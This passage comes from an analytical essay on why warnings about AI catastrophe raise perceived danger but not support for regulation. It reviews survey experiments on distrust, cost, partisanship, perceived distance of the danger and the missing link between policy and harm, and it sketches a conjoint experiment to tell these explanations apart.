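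Getting a vaccine is also very different from supporting a law, because a vaccine protects the person who gets it, while one person's support for a regulator changes almost nothing. The environment is probably the closest of the topics to AI policy, since individuals can't solve its problems alone. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear had an effect of only 0.06 SD on intentions and behavior related to the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 SD for messages about the environment and society.

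Another problem with Witte's model is that people who control their fear by dismissing the warning should report little or no increase in perceived danger. The model therefore doesn't explain why people who do see more danger don't want more regulation. Simple doubt fits better, since people can accept that AI is dangerous without thinking the proposed law would help. The Oxford results on perceived efficacy are consistent with this, though they are only correlations.

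### Distrust of the government that would act

People may think that a good regulator could reduce the danger but doubt that their own government would create one. A warning can add to this doubt by suggesting that politicians have already let the problem get out of control.

The best evidence comes from a study of economic inequality, *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 4,000 Americans online. Half saw where their household stood in the income distribution and how much it would have earned if all incomes had grown at the same rate since 1980. They also saw a chart suggesting that high taxes on the rich needn't slow economic growth, and learned that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay the estate tax, a federal tax on inheritances.

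| Outcome | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10.4 points |
| Raise income taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5.0 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3.3 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +35.7 points |
| Trust the government always or most of the time | 16% | −2.9 points |

Concern about inequality rose, but support for food stamps and for a tax credit for low-paid workers didn't rise significantly. Apart from the estate tax, the policy effects were small, which is less surprising given that concern rose by only about 0.23 SD. Support for the tax on millionaires rose by about half as much as concern did, and support for a higher minimum wage by about a third as much. These ratios are roughly what the steeper slopes in research on AI would predict, although the chart about growth may have raised support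 for taxes directly.

About 20% of the group that saw the information quit the survey, compared with 9% of the control group. The people who finished were similar in politics and income across the two groups, and the follow-up experiments mostly avoided this difference in dropout.

One of these follow-ups tested the effect of distrust directly. In a sample of about 900 people, Kuziemko and colleagues asked some participants questions that reminded them of things they disliked about politics, such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. This lowered trust in government by 5.8 percentage points without changing how serious people thought poverty was. Support for aid to the poor, food stamps and public housing each fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

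We can use this to check whether distrust was strong enough to explain the main result. The reminders lowered support for aid to the poor by about 0.15 SD. The original information lowered trust half as much as the reminders did, so it might have lowered support for such policies by about 0.08 SD. A 0.23 SD rise in concern would raise support by about the same amount if support rose a third as fast as concern. Distrust could therefore have canceled the effect of greater concern. This assumes that the reminders worked only by lowering trust, but reading about lobbyists may also have made people cynical about public spending for other reasons.

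The reminders didn't reduce support for the minimum wage. Kuziemko and colleagues point out that employers pay it, whereas food stamps require the government to collect and hand out money. If that difference matters, distrust should weaken support for a basic income or government retraining more than support for rules that make AI companies test their systems. Distrust would then explain the null results on job loss better than it would explain any gap between worry about catastrophe and support for regulation.

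Direct evidence on AI is mixed. In the AIMS survey, trust in government only weakly predicted support for bans and for slowing AI development. Based on those figures, a warning that lowered trust by 0.1 SD would reduce support by less than 0.02 SD. But distrust could matter more if it keeps people who worry about AI from turning to the government, and averages across all respondents don't show whether it does.

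Something similar seems to happen with climate policy. In European countries with low political trust, such as Poland and Spain, even people who believe in climate change don't support higher taxes on fossil fuels, according to Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action*. People in high-trust countries such as Sweden are more open to these taxes. The countries also differ in wealth and in how much people depend on cars and coal, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

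Trippenbach and colleagues report that women and people on lower incomes are more worried about AI's effects, and that poorer people tend to trust institutions less. Some of the people most worried about AI may therefore be among the least willing to rely on the government.

Distrust of companies, unlike distrust of government, raises support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted industry less were more supportive of limits on fossil fuels. A warning that presents AI companies as reckless could therefore raise support for rules even if it also makes the government look weak.

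### What the policy costs and who pays

A warning usually describes what might happen if nobody acts, but not the downsides of acting. Someone can find the warning convincing and still think that a pause would delay medical advances or that a robot tax would raise prices.

In research on nearly 120,000 people in 33 countries, the strongest predictors of support for climate taxes and laws are how fair and effective people think the policies are. Knowledge about climate change is only weakly related to support. If AI is similar, campaigners who teach people about the danger are addressing one of the weaker influences on support for regulation.

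These are correlations, however, and people who like a policy for any reason will tend to call it fair. Kuziemko and colleagues' results on the estate tax provide better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to learn how few pay it. Only 12% of the control group could pick out the correct share of deaths that lead to the tax, slightly worse than random guessing. In a follow-up experiment, support for increasing the tax was 29 percentage points higher among people shown a single slide with this fact and a picture of a mansion, and 11 points higher among those shown a plain version without the picture.

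The slide with the mansion changed people's views of the policy but had little effect on their concern about inequality, which rose by 3.8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The effect on support also seems to have lasted. Among 145 people from the full-information group and its control group who returned a month later, the difference in support was still 20 percentage points, down from 34.

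The estate tax may be an unusual case because many Americans wrongly believe that most families have to pay it. Kuziemko and colleagues warn against expecting such large effects elsewhere. They cite an earlier experiment in which correcting people's badly mistaken beliefs about welfare didn't change their support for it.

It would also be hard to make a similar slide about a pause in AI development. Researchers can look up how many estates pay a tax, but nobody knows how much a pause would cost or who would pay most of it. Researchers could still describe policies with different stated costs and test whether a warning has more effect when the stated cost is low.

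### Values and party come first

People may decide whether they like regulation long before they read about AI. Someone who thinks governments usually make things worse can come to see AI as more dangerous and still oppose regulating it, because their opposition is based on their view of government.

Immigration is the standard example. On the political science site Good Authority, John Sides recalls a study in which Americans thought that 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. One might expect people who learn the true figure to become more welcoming to immigrants.

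Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, used seven survey experiments over 11 years to test whether telling people the correct number of immigrants changes their views on immigration. In one experiment, people's estimates fell by 6 percentage points if they read the correct number, and by 11 points if the researchers explicitly corrected their own estimates, according to Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018). But the information didn't consistently change people's views on immigration, including whether they wanted more or less of it.

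*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) reports that giving Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare also had little effect on their attitudes. The researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to protect a view they already hold, and to "shifting goalposts." For example, someone who learns that immigrants use less welfare than they thought may decide that their real objection was about crime.

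A person who learns that experts consider AI dangerous might say that the real problem is bureaucracy or competition with China. In the Oxford data, Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it, which fits the idea that values matter.

Other immigration experiments suggest instead that facts can change policy views, even on a very partisan subject, provided they are facts people care about. *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants* concludes that telling people how many immigrants there are isn't enough, but that correcting mistaken beliefs about what immigrants are like is more promising. *Immigration is difficult* (2025) finds that informing voters about immigration policy makes their views more favorable to immigration. The size of the immigrant population may not be a fact people care about, and the probability of an AI catastrophe may not be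 either.

AI policy is a much newer subject than immigration, so people have had less time to attach their views on it to a party. If values were the main obstacle, warnings should raise support for regulation less as the parties take clearer positions on AI, and should do so mainly among people with weak party loyalties. A party leader's endorsement should also change support without changing perceived danger. None of the AI experiments has reported a clear test of these predictions.

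### The danger seems far off, or the number means little

Someone may agree that AI could be catastrophic but think there is plenty of time to deal with it. Unlike someone who doubts the danger, this person may support strict rules once AI becomes more capable.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans whether they agreed and why. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers grouped these respondents' reasons by theme.

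| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |

The most common reason respondents gave was that something else matters more, not that AI is safe. One person wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad." Another recalled writing a paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and added that humanity was still here. Many respondents seemed to think that nobody needs to act now if AI can't yet cause extinction. Rethink Priorities finds this striking, because people might need years to prepare.

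These answers show why a warning might raise perceived danger without making AI a priority, but they are weak evidence about policy. The statement did not mention any law, and it invited comparison with nuclear war, which a person could reject and still want a regulator. People's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that led them to disagree, and the answers predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026.

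Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons why the risk of extinction might not motivate people. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, and so don't realize how quickly AI could become dangerous. Another is that people engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Nuclear war also threatens civilization, and a 1983 film about it, *The Day After*, did influence public opinion, but they say that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

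They also argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis gives this some support, although they found none for the specific predictions they tested from terror management theory, which the argument is based on. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 SD, compared with 0.34 SD for other messages. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but the messages also covered different topics. Messages that mentioned death still worked, and when researchers waited more than two weeks, the two kinds of message had similar effects.

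In Menon and Zhang's experiment on job loss, giving people earlier dates didn't raise their support for policy, which is some evidence against the idea that people hold back mainly because the danger seems far off. But the earlier dates also didn't make people expect the losses any sooner. No comparable experiment has varied the date of a catastrophe and measured policy support.

A related possibility is that people raise their stated probability without thinking through what it implies. Someone who has just read that experts fear extinction may change an answer from 5% to 15% because the survey asked for a number, without deciding what a 15% chance of extinction would mean for their savings, their children or their vote. We would then expect the number to rise while worry, priorities and policy views stayed the same, and to fall back soon afterward. Researchers could check by asking the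 question again a few weeks later, but the catastrophe experiments with control groups haven't reported such a follow-up.

### The policy seems unrelated to the harm

A warning may convince people that they need protection, but they may still not know which policy would provide it. For example, someone who knows AI mainly as a chatbot may not see how licensing large AI models could prevent a biological attack.

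Kuziemko and colleagues tested this idea with two versions of a message about poverty. In the first, people drew up a minimal monthly budget for a family like their own and saw how it compared with the poverty line. This raised the share who called poverty a very serious problem by 8.9 percentage points but had almost no effect on support for policies to reduce it. In the second, people did a similar exercise and then saw how the minimum wage and food stamps help such a family.

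The second version raised support for the minimum wage, food stamps and public housing, even though it didn't significantly raise concern about poverty. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that hearing how a program helps may make the problem seem less severe. A campaigner who chose between the two messages by how much concern they raised would pick the wrong one.

The increases in support were modest. Except for the minimum wage, they were about 10% to 15% of the difference between liberals and conservatives. The researchers tested the two versions in separate experiments, so comparing the versions with each other is less reliable than comparing each with its own control group. Besides supplying a missing link, the extra slides showed that the programs work, which could have raised support by reducing doubt or distrust.

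Some evidence on AI is similar. According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that describing how AI could replace jobs increased support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. These people may have found it easier to see how regulation could affect jobs. But people who know more about technology also differ from others in education and income, and the finding applies to only part of the sample.

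People who see more danger may not see how regulation would reduce it. This is a plausible explanation for some weak results, such as Battiston and colleagues' null result on regulating technology companies. It is less convincing for a pause, since most people can see how halting development might prevent a dangerous system from being built. The Oxford results fit this, because the most frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a pause.

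### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can account for both kinds of gap. The table's middle column shows why perceived danger might rise when support for a policy doesn't, and the last column shows why support might rise when perceived danger doesn't.

| Explanation | Why a warning might not raise support | What could raise support by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | People think the policy would fail | Evidence that a similar policy worked |
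| Distrust | People expect the government to misuse or mismanage it | Putting a trusted body in charge |
| Cost and fairness | The policy still seems too expensive or unfair | A lower price, or a fairer way to share it |
| Values and party | People dislike regulation or follow their party | An endorsement from their own side |
| Distance | People think they can wait | A reason why the policy must start early |
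| Missing link | People don't see how the policy addresses the harm | An explanation of how it would work |

A shallow probability explains why perceived danger might rise without support for policy, but not why support might rise without perceived danger. Concern for other people, which might explain the ChatGPT results on retraining, explains only why support might rise alone.

People can see more danger without wanting more regulation for several reasons, and to tell these apart, researchers would need to vary the policy as well as the warning. They could randomly assign people to read either a warning about an AI-assisted biological attack or a neutral text. Everyone would then rate six proposals for licensing powerful AI systems. The proposals would vary at random in their cost to a household, who runs the licensing, which party supports it and when it begins. Some would include evidence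 that similar licensing has worked in another industry, and some would explain how licensing could prevent an attack.

The important result would be which features of a proposal make the warning more effective. If the warning raises support for proposals run by an independent scientific body but not for those run by a federal agency, distrust of the government explains why the warning fails. If people prefer the scientific body by the same margin whether or not they saw the warning, they distrust the government, but that doesn't explain the warning's failure. Similarly, if the warning worked only when the proposal explained how licensing prevents attacks, a good explanation would be that people don't otherwise see how regulation would reduce the danger.

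Testing whether cost explains the result requires a wide range of prices. A warning may not raise support for a very cheap proposal, because people already support it, or for a very expensive one, because the benefit is still too small to justify the price. If people weigh costs and benefits as the household in the example does, the warning should raise support most at prices in between.

The experiment could also separate doubts about the government's competence from distrust of its motives. These are easy to confuse because people who distrust the government usually expect its policies to fail. If evidence of past success makes the federal agency as popular as the scientific body, people mainly doubted the agency's competence. If the agency remains less popular, they may suspect its motives, as Kuziemko and colleagues' respondents did when they thought about politicians and wealthy donors.

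The study would need far fewer people if each person rated several proposals. If each rated only one, detecting a feature that changes the warning's effect by 0.06 SD would again take about 35,000 people. If each rated three proposals with the feature and three without it, about 2,900 people could be enough, assuming half the variation in ratings came from differences between people. The number would be higher if people varied a lot in how they reacted to the feature.

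To test whether people's higher estimates of the danger were only a passing reaction to the survey, the researchers should ask everyone again a month later about the danger and the proposals. If people who read the warning still see more danger than the control group but support none of the proposals more, their answers were probably more than a passing reaction, and the gap between perceived danger and support for regulation would need another explanation.
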